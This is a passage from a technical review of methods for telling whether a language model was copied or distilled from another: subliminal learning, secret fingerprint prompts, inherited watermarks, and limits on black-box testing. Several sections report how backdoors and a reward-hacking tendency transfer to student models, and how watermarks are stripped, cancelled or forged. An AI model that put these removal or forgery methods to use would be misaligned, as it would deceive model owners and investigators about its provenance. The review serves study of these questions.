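Because the score uses the inverse of each distance, a few almost exact agreements count for more than many fairly close ones. Ignoring $\epsilon$, a candidate at distances of 0.01 and 1 on two images scores 50.5, while a candidate at 0.1 on both scores 10. The first candidate scores higher even though its average distance is five times as large. This weighting makes sense if almost exact agreement on a strange image suggests that one model was trained on the other's outputs, while rough agreement suggests only that both are competent.

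Shi and colleagues report that they improved accuracy over the best existing methods by 59.6 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by 71.2 percent on the larger ImageNet, and by 20 percent for image generators. We cannot assume the same gains for language models. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so student and teacher always answer in the same terms, but two language models may divide text into different tokens and write replies of different lengths.

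### What students learn from unrelated data

All these methods assume that a student model picks up habits visible in its teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also acquire a preference that its training data never mentions, and called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The teacher is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers, and the student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. The student may then answer "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

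This suggests a way to identify a teacher by its odd preferences, even if the suspect's developer had removed every obvious trace from the training data. The method's success would depend largely on whether the student and teacher started with the same weights.

A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the two begin with identical weights and the teacher's preference comes from a small change $d$ to its own. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J d$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The part of this change that points in the direction of $d$ is proportional to

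$$d^\top J^\top J d = \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and usually moves the student somewhat towards that change. So a student trained to copy the teacher's numbers can also pick up its love of cats. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different. The argument is only a rough guide to the cat experiment, where the preference came from an instruction and the changes need not be small.

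*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the link between an animal and certain numbers is random noise in the particular teacher model, with no meaning behind it. If so, there is no reason to expect the same link in another model.

Cloud and colleagues found that preferences did not transfer through number lists between models with different starting weights, but later experiments found weak transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared each with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than every control. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed,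 19 percent did, far more than chance would produce. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 for different ones.

The preference spreads more easily if the student learns from the teacher's full list of token probabilities, which outsiders seldom see. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's model. The signal is less hidden because the list includes probabilities for the animals' names even when the text never mentions them. Excluding those names sharply reduced the transfer.

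Researchers also disagree about how readily the effect appears between identical models. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from an instruction. Nief and colleagues saw no effect when they trained all the weights, and concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small add-on to them.

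*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion was too strong. With about 26,000 number lists, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 different lists, the student whose weights were all trained also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective. The amount of fresh data therefore matters, and a developer who distils a model on a large scale has plenty of it.

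Models can pass on more than animal preferences this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a better ability to count letters, a *backdoor* (a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger) and a tendency to hack in a simulated task, but notes that the effect is sensitive to the precise set-up.

Even when a preference does transfer, it may not show under the instruction a tester uses. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model that preferred wolves, under an instruction saying the student was ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its replies about animals. Under Qwen's standard instruction, it did so in only 0.9 percent, down from 8.9 percent before this training. A tester using the standard instruction would have seen no sign of a connection to the teacher.

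A rival developer will usually start from different weights and use whatever instructions it likes. If its model lacks the original's odd preferences, that is therefore very weak evidence that the model did not learn from the original, unless the original's owner deliberately planted a mark that passes to student models. Ordinary answers are better evidence. Rawat and colleagues' student models all differed in size from their teachers, so they could not have shared their starting weights, yet a thousand worked solutions were enough for the referenced score to rank the right teacher first.

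## Marks planted by the owner: secret responses and watermarks

Nikolić and colleagues needed control models to judge whether a resemblance was suspicious, and Rawat and colleagues needed an earlier version of the suspect model. Choosing either badly can lead to a false accusation. An owner who prepares before release can avoid much of this problem by planting a secret, randomly chosen pattern in the model or its answers. An unrelated model may share the original's writing habits for many innocent reasons, but it can match the secret pattern only by chance, and the owner can calculate how likely that is.

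This has a cost. Huang and colleagues point out that a planted mark may make the model worse.

### Secret questions and answers

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model!*, train a model to give particular answers to ten secret questions. A question can be a string of ten random tokens or a sensible question that hardly anyone would ask. The answers are ordinary phrases such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the questions and counts how many replies begin with the planted answer.

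The researchers want such a mark to have five properties. The table gives each one with their main result for it.

| Property | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The model stays useful, and outsiders cannot easily spot the mark | The largest fall on any of six exams was 6.2 percent |
| Efficiency | The owner needs few questions | One round of ten was enough for unaltered models |
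| Persistence | The mark survives new instructions and other changes in how the model is used | Under seven unusual instructions, the planted answer kept a probability above 99 percent for random questions and averaged 83 percent for sensible ones |
| Robustness | The mark survives changes to the weights | Compression to 8 bits lowered that probability by less than 2.5 points |
| Unforgeability | Nobody can invent a claim to someone else's model | A hash function chooses the answers |

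Secret pairs planted by other methods can stop working when the model's instructions change. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to plant large numbers of pairs. When Russinovich and colleagues tried it, the pairs always worked under an ordinary instruction, but fewer than 10 percent worked when the instructions asked for an unusual style, such as talking like a pirate. A different setting raised this to about 90 percent but made the model worse at following instructions in general. Russinovich and colleagues instead train each pair under many different instructions.

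The hash function guards against a rival who asks someone else's model some odd questions, records the replies and claims to have planted them. A hash function turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without running the function. Here the text consists of the question, the full set of ten questions and a list of 256 permitted answers, and the resulting number selects the answer from the list. The rival would need questions whose hashes select the replies the model already gives. The chance of this happening for all ten questions is one in $256^{10}$, or about one in $10^{24}$.

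A real copy may have lost some of its planted answers, so the owner has to accept fewer than ten matches. If an unmarked model matches each pair with probability $p$, the chance of at least $m$ matches is

$$P(X \geq m) = \sum_{i=m}^{10} \binom{10}{i} p^i (1-p)^{10-i}.$$

Russinovich and colleagues take $p$ to be one in a thousand, which is higher than the rates they measured. That makes the probability of five or more accidental matches about 2.5 in 10 trillion. Their own rule requires only two matches, and an unmarked model would pass it about 4.5 times in 100,000. The two-match rule detects damaged copies more often. If further training left each pair with a 30 percent chance of working, the two-match rule would detect the copy 85 percent of the time and the five-match rule only 15 percent.

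These figures assume that the tester asks one set of questions once. In the researchers' own results, one Llama model that had been trained further and told to begin every reply with "ANSWER:" needed 270 trials to have a 99 percent chance of producing two matches. A trial appears to mean one pass through the ten questions. Over 270 passes, an unmarked model with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt would also produce two matches about 72 percent of the time. A tester who repeats the questions therefore has to raise the threshold, and so does a judge when a claimant may have tried thousands of question sets and presented only the one that passed.

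Two honest parties can also have marks in the same model. Suppose one company publishes a model, a second trains it further and adds its own pairs, and a third copies the result. Both earlier companies can then find their marks in the copy. Russinovich and colleagues would settle the dispute by date, since the first company can show that its mark was already in the second company's version. Each demonstration reveals the questions used, so an owner would be wise to keep some pairs in reserve.

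### Why the secret pairs rarely reach a student

A modified copy starts with the original's weights, which include the planted answers. A student learns from the original's replies to prompts chosen by the student's developer. If those prompts never include the secret questions, the training data won't contain the planted answers.

Research on backdoors supports this explanation, since a secret pair is technically a harmless backdoor. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that backdoors set off by a combination of words passed to students more strongly when more of the training prompts contained at least one of those words. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), teachers based on Google's Gemma responded to a trigger anywhere in a prompt. Their students responded only when it came at the end, and so did models trained on the same kind of data without a teacher. This suggests that the students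 learned the response from examples in their training data rather than absorbing the teacher's version.

Subliminal learning is a possible exception, but mainly when student and teacher share their starting weights. A student built on another company's model will probably not give the secret responses. A positive result is therefore easier to interpret than Nikolić and colleagues' token matches, which a close enough clone could also produce. Several matching pairs are strong evidence that the weights themselves were copied.

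### A bias in the choice of words

To detect distillation, the owner needs a mark that appears in ordinary answers. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a secret key creates in the choice of tokens. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the best-known scheme to Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before each new token, the software uses a hash of the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then adds a constant $\delta$ to the raw score of every favoured token. The division changes from one phrase to the next, so no word is favoured everywhere and a reader is unlikely to notice the pattern.

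Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the favoured tokens. If $g$ of the $T$ tokens in a text are favoured, and each list contains a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, unmarked text of 10,000 tokens should contain about 5,000 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If the tester counts 5,200, then $z = 200/50 = 4$, which unmarked text would reach about three times in 100,000. The same 52 percent in a text of 1,000 tokens gives a $z$ of only 1.26, which could easily arise by chance, so a faint bias is strong evidence only when there is enough text.

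Commercial developers now use watermarks. Pan and colleagues say that Google's SynthID-Text is built into the Gemini chatbots. It draws several candidate tokens and picks one through a knockout tournament decided by a key. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that every Claude model released after August 2 would mark all of its text with a method based on SynthID-Text, and that users could not turn this off.

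### How a student inherits the bias

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a watermark can pass to a model trained on marked text. They call this *radioactivity*, a term from earlier work on images. If the watermark's key favours "shines" after "the sun", the original will write "the sun shines" unusually often, and a student will learn this as normal usage.

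The student's bias is weak because it exists only after phrases that occurred in the training data, so Sander and colleagues concentrate on those phrases. If they can run the student themselves, they give it marked text from the original and score the token it predicts at each position. If they can only read its replies, they prompt it with the original's questions and score only the tokens that follow phrases common in the original's output. For the text-only version, they scored 600,000 tokens, which they estimate would take about 10,000 requests.

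In their main experiment, a Llama-2 chat model wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, and the older Llama-1 was trained on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. The table gives the smallest share of marked data at which they report a p-value below $10^{-5}$.

| Access to the student | Owner kept the answers used in training | Owner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Can run the model | 1% | 5% |
| Text only | 1% | 10% |

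An owner usually won't know which answers a rival collected, so the right-hand column is more realistic.

Sander and colleagues had to correct for false positives that arose because the prompts contained marked text and models often repeat phrases from their prompts. Without a correction, the average p-value for innocent models in the text-only test was below $10^{-30}$, when it should have been about 0.5. It rose to 0.42 after they counted each combination of tokens only once and ignored any that had appeared in the prompt. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another source of false positives. The calculation is valid only if the owner applies the bias token by token. If the owner selects text for its favoured tokens in some other way, an innocent model that writes like the original will also predict too many of them.

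When the test is valid, a tiny p-value is stronger evidence than in Rawat and colleagues' study, where a similar style alone could produce one. No natural style should match a random key, so a tiny p-value here is strong evidence that the student was trained on marked text. It doesn't show how the developer got that text, and developers will collect more marked text by accident as it spreads from Claude and Gemini.

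An imitation may acquire the owner's mark even if its developer never uses the original's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), student models received only numerical scores for their own answers. The scoring model's owner had planted a mark by making it prefer certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem, and the students still acquired that mark. Continued training weakened the mark without erasing it, and deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further.

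### Faded, cancelled and forged marks

Whether a watermark passes to a student depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the favoured list. Pan and colleagues trained a Llama model on 200,000 marked answers and tested a million tokens of its text for the watermark. When the list depended on one preceding token, the evidence of the watermark was overwhelming. With two, the p-value was $1.7 \times 10^{-23}$, and with three it was 0.14, which is no evidence. SynthID-Text was already undetectable in the students' text with two. Longer phrases recur less often in the training data, so the student has fewer chances to learn what follows them.

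Claude's watermark may therefore be of little use for detecting distillation if it depends on longer phrases. However, Pan and colleagues scored the student's ordinary text without concentrating on familiar phrases, so a better test might have found more. *TextSeal* (2026) used the version that requires running the student, and reports that all three watermarks it tried passed strongly to students. Its best result had a p-value of $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$. That calculation gives more weight to positions where the model had a choice of token, since a watermark has little effect where only one word makes sense.

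Marks from several teachers can also interfere with each other. Pan and colleagues found much weaker evidence for both watermarks when half of the training data came from a teacher with the Kirchenbauer watermark and half from one with SynthID-Text. In an extreme case, where two teachers favoured exactly opposite tokens, the student showed no detectable trace of either mark. Adding more teachers with random keys made detection harder but left the student's performance about the same. A developer could therefore lose the marks just by training on output from many teachers.

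Studies of watermark removal reach different conclusions depending on what the developer knows and does. When Sander and colleagues gave a student a second round of training on human-written text, the p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) had found that models taught to produce watermarked text lost this ability after training on normal text. Pan and colleagues considered a developer who tries to hide the distillation and controls how the student generates its answers. Their best method raised the p-value above 0.01 in every setting they tried, with little or no loss in exam scores. Rewriting the training data instead left strong marks detectable and lowered the student's score on a conversation test by 15 to 32 percent.

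Pan and colleagues used one teacher and two small students, so the exact figures may not apply to a large commercial model. Still, their result means that a missing watermark is weak evidence against copying when a developer had a reason to remove it.

*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) showed that a watermark can also be forged, so that one model's text carries another model's mark. This works because a student model inherits the watermark of the model whose output it was trained on, the same property that owners rely on to detect distillation. A tester who finds the mark in a text therefore cannot be certain that the original wrote it, and a model trained on forged text might look like the original's student.

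### Choosing words that a student will learn

An owner can strengthen the inherited bias by increasing $\delta$, but this makes the answers worse. The ordinary watermark gives every favoured token the same boost, even those that make no sense in context. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) tries to apply the boost where a student will learn most from it. Despite the name, the method plants a watermark rather than looking for a natural fingerprint.

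The owner doesn't know what model a rival will train, so the method uses a *proxy student*, a smaller model that stands in for it. At each step the proxy assigns a probability $q_t$ to every possible next token $t$. If $S$ is the list of favoured tokens, the method computes

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbf{1}\{t \in S\} - L), \qquad L = \sum_{i \in S} q_i,$$

where the expression in braces equals 1 for a favoured token and 0 for any other. It multiplies $\Delta_t$ by a strength $\lambda$ and adds the result to the original's own score for that token.

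Suppose the original and the proxy both give the next word in a sentence a 60 percent chance of being "so", 39.9 percent "then" and 0.1 percent "banana", and the key favours only "banana". An ordinary watermark with $\delta = 5$ would raise the chance of "banana" to about 13 percent and often ruin the sentence. In the new method, $\Delta$ for "banana" is only 0.001, so even with $\lambda = 64$ its probability rises to just 0.11 percent. If the key favours "so" instead, $\Delta$ is 0.24 for "so" and $-0.24$ for "then", and the original will almost always write "so". The sentence still makes sense, and the student can easily learn the favoured word because it was already likely.

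The formula estimates how much a training step on each token would increase the proxy's probability of choosing favoured tokens. Computing this exactly would require a separate calculation through the whole network for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a training step which raises one token's score leaves the others unchanged, and that all scores are equally easy to change. They prove that these assumptions hold if training changes only the network's final layer. When training changes the whole network, the assumptions are approximations, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

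The prompts in those experiments were 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 8,192 conversation prompts from OASST1, and 674 programming tasks from MBPP. For mathematics and conversation, the teacher was a Qwen-based model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the proxy was a smaller Qwen model. The student was either the same model as the proxy or a Llama model. The tester usually did not have the student's exact training data and instead used new answers to the same prompts.

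To decide whether a student carries the mark, Xu and colleagues measure the share $s$ of favoured tokens over $n$ different contexts and calculate

$$p = \exp(-2n(s-\gamma)^2).$$

This is a deliberately cautious upper limit. For 5,200 favoured tokens out of 10,000, it gives 0.0003, about ten times the value from the $z$ statistic.

The method usually gave stronger evidence than the ordinary watermark at the same answer quality. In one comparison on GSM8K with equal teacher accuracy, its p-value was 0.01, while the ordinary watermark's was 0.09. The researchers also trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic case, where the student differed from the proxy and the tester saw only text, the method could detect 55 percent of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones, compared with 24 percent for the ordinary watermark. Because the test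 included only 100 unmarked students, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

Both methods made the teacher much less accurate. In that trial it scored 67 percent on GSM8K with the new method and 66 percent with the ordinary watermark. It had scored about 80 percent at a weaker setting ($\lambda = 64$), and fell to about 40 percent at the strongest setting the researchers illustrate ($\lambda = 384$). Few companies would accept even the smaller loss for all their customers. Sander and colleagues obtained much smaller p-values without such damage, probably because their student trained for longer on more text and because mathematics leaves less freedom in the choice of words.

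Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the answers they send to customers suspected of distillation. If those customers also collect unmarked answers through other accounts, the share of marked training data falls, which weakens the evidence. When the share was very small, neither method worked well and the new one lost its advantage.

### A signature in the weights

*How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to plant a mark in the teacher's weights instead of changing how each token is chosen. The owner selects a set of the teacher's neurons, for example 32, that are active fairly often but not all the time. For each neuron, a secret key assigns small increases or decreases to the probabilities of 256 tokens. The owner then trains the teacher to make those changes whenever the neuron is active, with a penalty for departing too far from its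 previous behaviour.

To test a suspect model, the owner takes each neuron in the original teacher and compares the suspect's token probabilities on texts that activate that neuron with its probabilities on texts that do not. The owner then subtracts the difference that the unmarked teacher would show, checks how well the remainder fits the secret key, and compares that fit with the fit of 1,000 random keys.

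The post tests one teacher, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and one smaller Qwen student. The method detected imitation when the student learned from the teacher's full token probabilities. When the student learned from text alone, the p-value was 0.035, which missed the post's threshold for detection. Outsiders normally have only text, so the method failed in the case that matters most to the owner of a commercial model. The method also needs the suspect's token probabilities, whereas Xu and colleagues' method needs only its replies.

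Because the signature is in the weights, a modified copy of the teacher should carry it too. A positive result would therefore not show whether the suspect's developer had copied the teacher's weights or trained on its outputs. Secret questions could help to determine which.

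## Why an imitator can pass any fixed test

An owner's secret questions are useful evidence only while they stay secret. A developer who learned all ten could train an unrelated model to give the planted answers, or train a stolen copy to stop giving them. Any test with fixed questions and scoring has a similar weakness. Mathematicians have studied this weakness since the 1950s, but their results rest on assumptions that a tester can sometimes avoid.

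### Any finite list of questions

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an observer who can feed inputs to a machine and see its outputs but cannot open it. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, credit Moore with introducing the basic framework for testing such machines, which have a finite number of *states*. In the version that later researchers mostly use, the current state and the input together determine the output and the next state. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would produce the same results, although a further experiment could tell them apart from the original.

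Suppose the original has one button and two states. In state 1 it outputs A and moves to state 2, and in state 2 it outputs B and moves back, so repeated presses give ABABAB. A tester who presses three times sees ABA. An imitator with three states can output A, B and A in turn and then stay in its third state, which gives ABAAAA, so it passes the test but would fail on a fourth press. A longer test has the same problem, because an imitator with 100 states can pass 100 presses and fail on the next one. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives the general construction. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, an imitator can behave like the original for $N$ inputs and differently after that.

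When a language model is tested in fresh conversations, an imitator only needs the original's answers to the questions on the test. It can answer any other question however it likes. This holds even if the original samples its answers randomly, because the imitator can store how often the original gives each answer and draw its own answers in the same proportions. It would then pass a two-sample test on those questions, however many times the tester repeated them.

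This argument holds for any finite, fixed list of questions. It shows that such an imitator exists, but not that a particular suspect is one. To build one deliberately, a developer would have to know or guess the questions.

### Limiting the size of the imitator

Engineers face a similar problem in *conformance testing*, where they check that a device, such as a circuit or communications software, follows its design. The tester knows the design completely and treats the device as a black box. According to Lee and Yannakakis, testers usually assume that the design has no redundant states and that each of its states can be reached from every other. They also assume that the device does not change during the test and has no more states than the design.

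The limit on states rules out Moore's imitators. In the one-button example, suppose the tester knows that the suspect has at most two states. A suspect that outputs A and then B must have changed state, because each state has only one output. If it then outputs A again, it must have returned to its first state and can only repeat itself from there. Three presses therefore prove that it will alternate forever. If the suspect may have three states, the tester needs four presses.

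Testers call a set of tests *complete* if passing it proves that a device within the assumed limits is equivalent to the design. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) notes that equivalence means giving equal outputs on all of infinitely many inputs, so a finite test can establish a fact about infinitely many cases. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found what is now called the W-method for constructing complete sets.

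Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, explain how it works. Each test begins with inputs that bring the design to a chosen state. It continues with one of the possible sequences of $e+1$ inputs, where $e$ is the number of extra states that the device may have. It ends with inputs that tell the design's states apart, to check that the device has arrived where it should. The number of tests grows in proportion to

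$$|S|^2\,|I|^{\,e+1},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states in the design and $|I|$ is the number of possible inputs. For a design with ten states and four inputs, the expression equals 400 when the device can have no extra states. Each extra state multiplies it by four, and with ten extra states it is about 420 million.

A combination lock, an example that goes back to Moore, shows why the amount of testing needed rises so fast. A keypad with ten digits that always outputs "closed" needs only one state. A lock that opens on a secret four-digit code needs four, to keep track of how many correct digits it has received. The two behave identically until someone enters the code, so a tester may have to try all 10,000 possibilities. Each digit added to the code requires only one more state in the lock but multiplies the number of possible codes by ten. Larrauri and Bloem say that this exponential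 factor is unavoidable.

Vaandrager and Melse consider a small limit on extra states unrealistic, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state of the device is at most $k$ inputs away from a state the tester already knows how to reach. This allows a number of extra states that grows exponentially with $k$, and they prove that two prominent families of existing tests remain complete under this assumption. The approach works well if faults lie close to normal operation, but it doesn't help against a long code, because only a small $k$ is practical.

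No comparable limit is practical for a language model, because its state includes the text it has read so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 100,000 tokens of text, there are about $10^{500{,}000}$ possible texts. Commercial services also break the other assumptions, because their answers are random and providers change the services. Passing a test therefore can't prove that a suspect is the original the way a complete test can prove that a simple circuit follows its design.

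### Any fixed way of scoring the answers

Keeping the questions secret and changing them every day may not stop an imitator if the answers are always scored in the same way. Suppose a test measures only average reply length and the average number of commas per 100 words. If the original averages 120 words and five commas per 100, a system that gives the same 120-word reply with six commas to every question will pass. New questions make no difference because the test never checks whether the reply fits the question.

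Measuring more features rules out this imitator but not every imitator. If a test depends on $k$ averages, an imitator can match all of them exactly by repeating some $k+1$ of the original's replies in the right proportions. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem in geometry. For a test with 50 averages, 51 stored replies are enough. The blind spot in Gao and colleagues' Hamming distance is a related weakness.

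Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved a much more general result. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the original answers "yes" to question $x$, and let $F$ be a family of tests, each of which gives a question a score $f(x)$ between $-1$ and $1$. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, there is an imitator $h$ such that

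$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)\,(g(x)-h(x))\big]\,\right| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every } f \in F,$$

where the average is over randomly drawn questions. Every test in the family correlates almost equally with the original's answers and the imitator's. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, stress that $g$ can be arbitrarily complex while $h$ has low complexity. How complex the imitator has to be depends on the tests and the tolerance, and hardly at all on the original.

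A short calculation shows why. Start with an imitator that says "yes" half the time to everything. If some test $f$ (or its negative) reveals a gap larger than $\epsilon$, add $\epsilon f$ to $h$. The average squared difference from the original then changes to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-h-\epsilon f)^2\big] \leq \mathbb{E}\big[(g-h)^2\big] - 2\epsilon^2 + \epsilon^2,$$

so each correction reduces it by at least $\epsilon^2$. If a correction pushes a probability below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the limit only reduces the difference further. The difference was at most $1/4$ to begin with, so the corrections must stop after at most $1/(4\epsilon^2)$ of them. For a tolerance of 0.05 that is 100 corrections, even if the family contains billions of tests.

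The resulting imitator is larger than any one of the tests, because it may contain 100 of them, so a sufficiently large test might still detect it. But *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that, for any fixed tolerance, some imitators of yes-or-no functions can pass even tests that are polynomially larger than the imitator (larger by a fixed power, such as its square). Both results depend on the tolerance, $\epsilon$. A gap too small to notice in one answer can become clear over thousands of answers, and an imitator that must also pass tests that use thousands of answers needs a smaller $\epsilon$ and usually more corrections.

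It would be a mistake to conclude that every language model has a small imitator that passes all practical tests. For whole texts rather than yes-or-no answers, Trevisan and colleagues consider strings of $n$ binary digits in which no string has a probability above $2^{k-n}$. The imitator that they construct to pass all tests of size $S$ has a size of at most

$$S \cdot \mathrm{poly}(1/\epsilon,\, 2^k),$$

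where "poly" stands for an expression built from fixed powers of the two quantities. The bound is useful when the original's output is nearly random, so that $k$ is small. Ordinary text is very far from random. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 131,000 takes 1,700 binary digits to write down. If the most likely reply has a probability of $2^{-200}$, then $k$ is 1,500, and the bound is far too large to tell us anything.

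### Passing by repeating stored answers

An imitator can also pass many fixed tests with a store of the original's own outputs. Arora and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved this for neural-network discriminators. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces images or other data, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real examples. Training aims for a generator whose output the discriminator cannot recognise. Leaving out constants, Arora and colleagues showed that a discriminator with $p$ adjustable weights cannot separate a distribution from

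$$m \approx \frac{p \log(p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

stored samples of it by more than $\epsilon$. With high probability, one random collection of that size defeats every discriminator of the given design at once. Showing the discriminator more examples of the real distribution doesn't help, because its capacity is limited by its $p$ weights.

The same thing happens with a finite list of tests. Suppose a tester has $K$ tests, each of which scores a single answer from 0 to 1, and an imitator has stored $m$ random answers from the original to the same question. The chance that the average score of the stored answers differs from the original's by more than $\epsilon$ on any test is at most $2K\exp(-2m\epsilon^2)$. With a million tests and a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.05, about 3,800 stored answers bring this chance down to 1 percent. The imitator's maker would not need to know what the tests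 were, only that each test scores answers separately.

Comparing the answers with each other could catch this imitator quickly. A language model seldom repeats a long reply word for word, but a system that draws from 3,800 stored replies has an even chance of repeating one within about 75 answers. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) used repeated images to estimate how varied a generator's output was. For the two smallest discriminators tested, a batch of 400 images had at least an even chance of containing duplicates, which suggests no more than about 115,000 equally likely images. The variety grew roughly in line with the size of the discriminator and then levelled off. The experiment covered only image generators from 2017, and the researchers called it a crude first test, but it suggests that real training can produce the lack of variety that the theorem allows.

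A richer set of discriminators can remove the blind spot in principle. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), discriminators can separate any two different distributions if weighted sums of them can approximate every bounded continuous function. However, enlarging the set makes results from a limited sample less reliable, because a large enough set will always contain some discriminators that respond to chance features of the sample. Another approach is to design the discriminator for the imitators one expects. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) reports that discriminators designed against a specific family of generators can have strong distinguishing power, which in principle prevents this loss of variety. Similarly, an auditor who suspects one of a few known substitutes can choose measurements on which those substitutes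 differ from the original.

### Naming a model from a stream of text

Investigators of disinformation or fraud often cannot query the suspected model and have only its texts. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that identifying the model is then often impossible, even with unlimited text. They use a framework from Gold (1967), where an observer reads an endless stream of texts from one source, in which every text the source can produce appears at least once. After each text, the observer names a model. The observer *identifies the source in the limit* if, from some point on, the name is always right.

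Imagine one model for every length $k$, which can write up to $k$ copies of the letter x in a row, and one further model with no limit. Suppose the longest string so far has 50 letters. An observer who always names the model with the lowest limit that fits the strings so far will name the 50-letter one. If the source is the unlimited model, longer strings will keep appearing and the observer will never settle on an answer. An observer who names the unlimited model instead will be wrong forever if the source is the 50-letter model, since no string will contradict the guess. No rule works for every possible source. Cebrian and colleagues argue that further training creates a similar series of models in practice, because someone can train a model to produce almost any finite set of texts.

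The difficulty disappears if the observer has a short list of candidates that can produce different sets of texts. Suppose one candidate can write strings of up to 10 letters, another up to 50, and a third any length. The observer can name the most restricted candidate that could have written everything seen so far. An 11-letter string rules out the first candidate, and a 51-letter string rules out the first two. Cebrian and colleagues prove that this works for any finite list, provided a program can check whether a given model could have produced a given text.

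They then claim that even two models can be enough to make identification impossible if the models answer at random. Both of their models can produce every string of x's, but with different probabilities. For example, a single x has a probability of 37.5 percent under one and 62.5 percent under the other. Someone who controls the order of the stream can show every possible string exactly once, shortest first. The stream is then the same for both models, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

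This works only because the stream doesn't show how often each model produces each string. If an observer drew 101 strings at random from the source and checked whether more than half of them were a single x, the verdict would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling could reveal the difference, but they also call their setting the most favourable one for the investigator and conclude that attribution which fails there will surely fail in practice. This doesn't follow, because their investigator gets unlimited text but not the frequencies, which are the main evidence in nearly every test of a model's identity.

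Their argument does show that a tester needs to know how often a model gives each answer. A language model's software gives every token some probability above zero, unless the provider cuts off the least likely ones. Almost any model could therefore have written almost any text, so the fact that a model could have written a suspicious message is no evidence that it did. An investigator with only a handful of messages, which a careful adversary chose to release, may have little else to go on. A tester who can question the suspect model many times and compare it with a few known models can identify it much more reliably. If the candidates' answer frequencies differ, the chance of naming the wrong one falls towards zero as the number of answers grows.

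Cebrian and colleagues also point to the growing number of candidates. They counted 359 language models and 112 datasets in January 2025. Training each open model further on any one of the datasets would produce more than 30,000 possible versions, and that number had been doubling about every six months. Most of these versions are hypothetical. Computing power is not the obstacle to checking a single text. By their idealised estimate, the Frontier supercomputer could compare a text of 100,000 tokens with all known models in 1.3 seconds, though checking all the AI-generated text that Americans produce in a year would take about 200 years. The harder problems are that many versions would be nearly identical and that an investigator's list cannot include a version nobody has published.

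### Fresh questions

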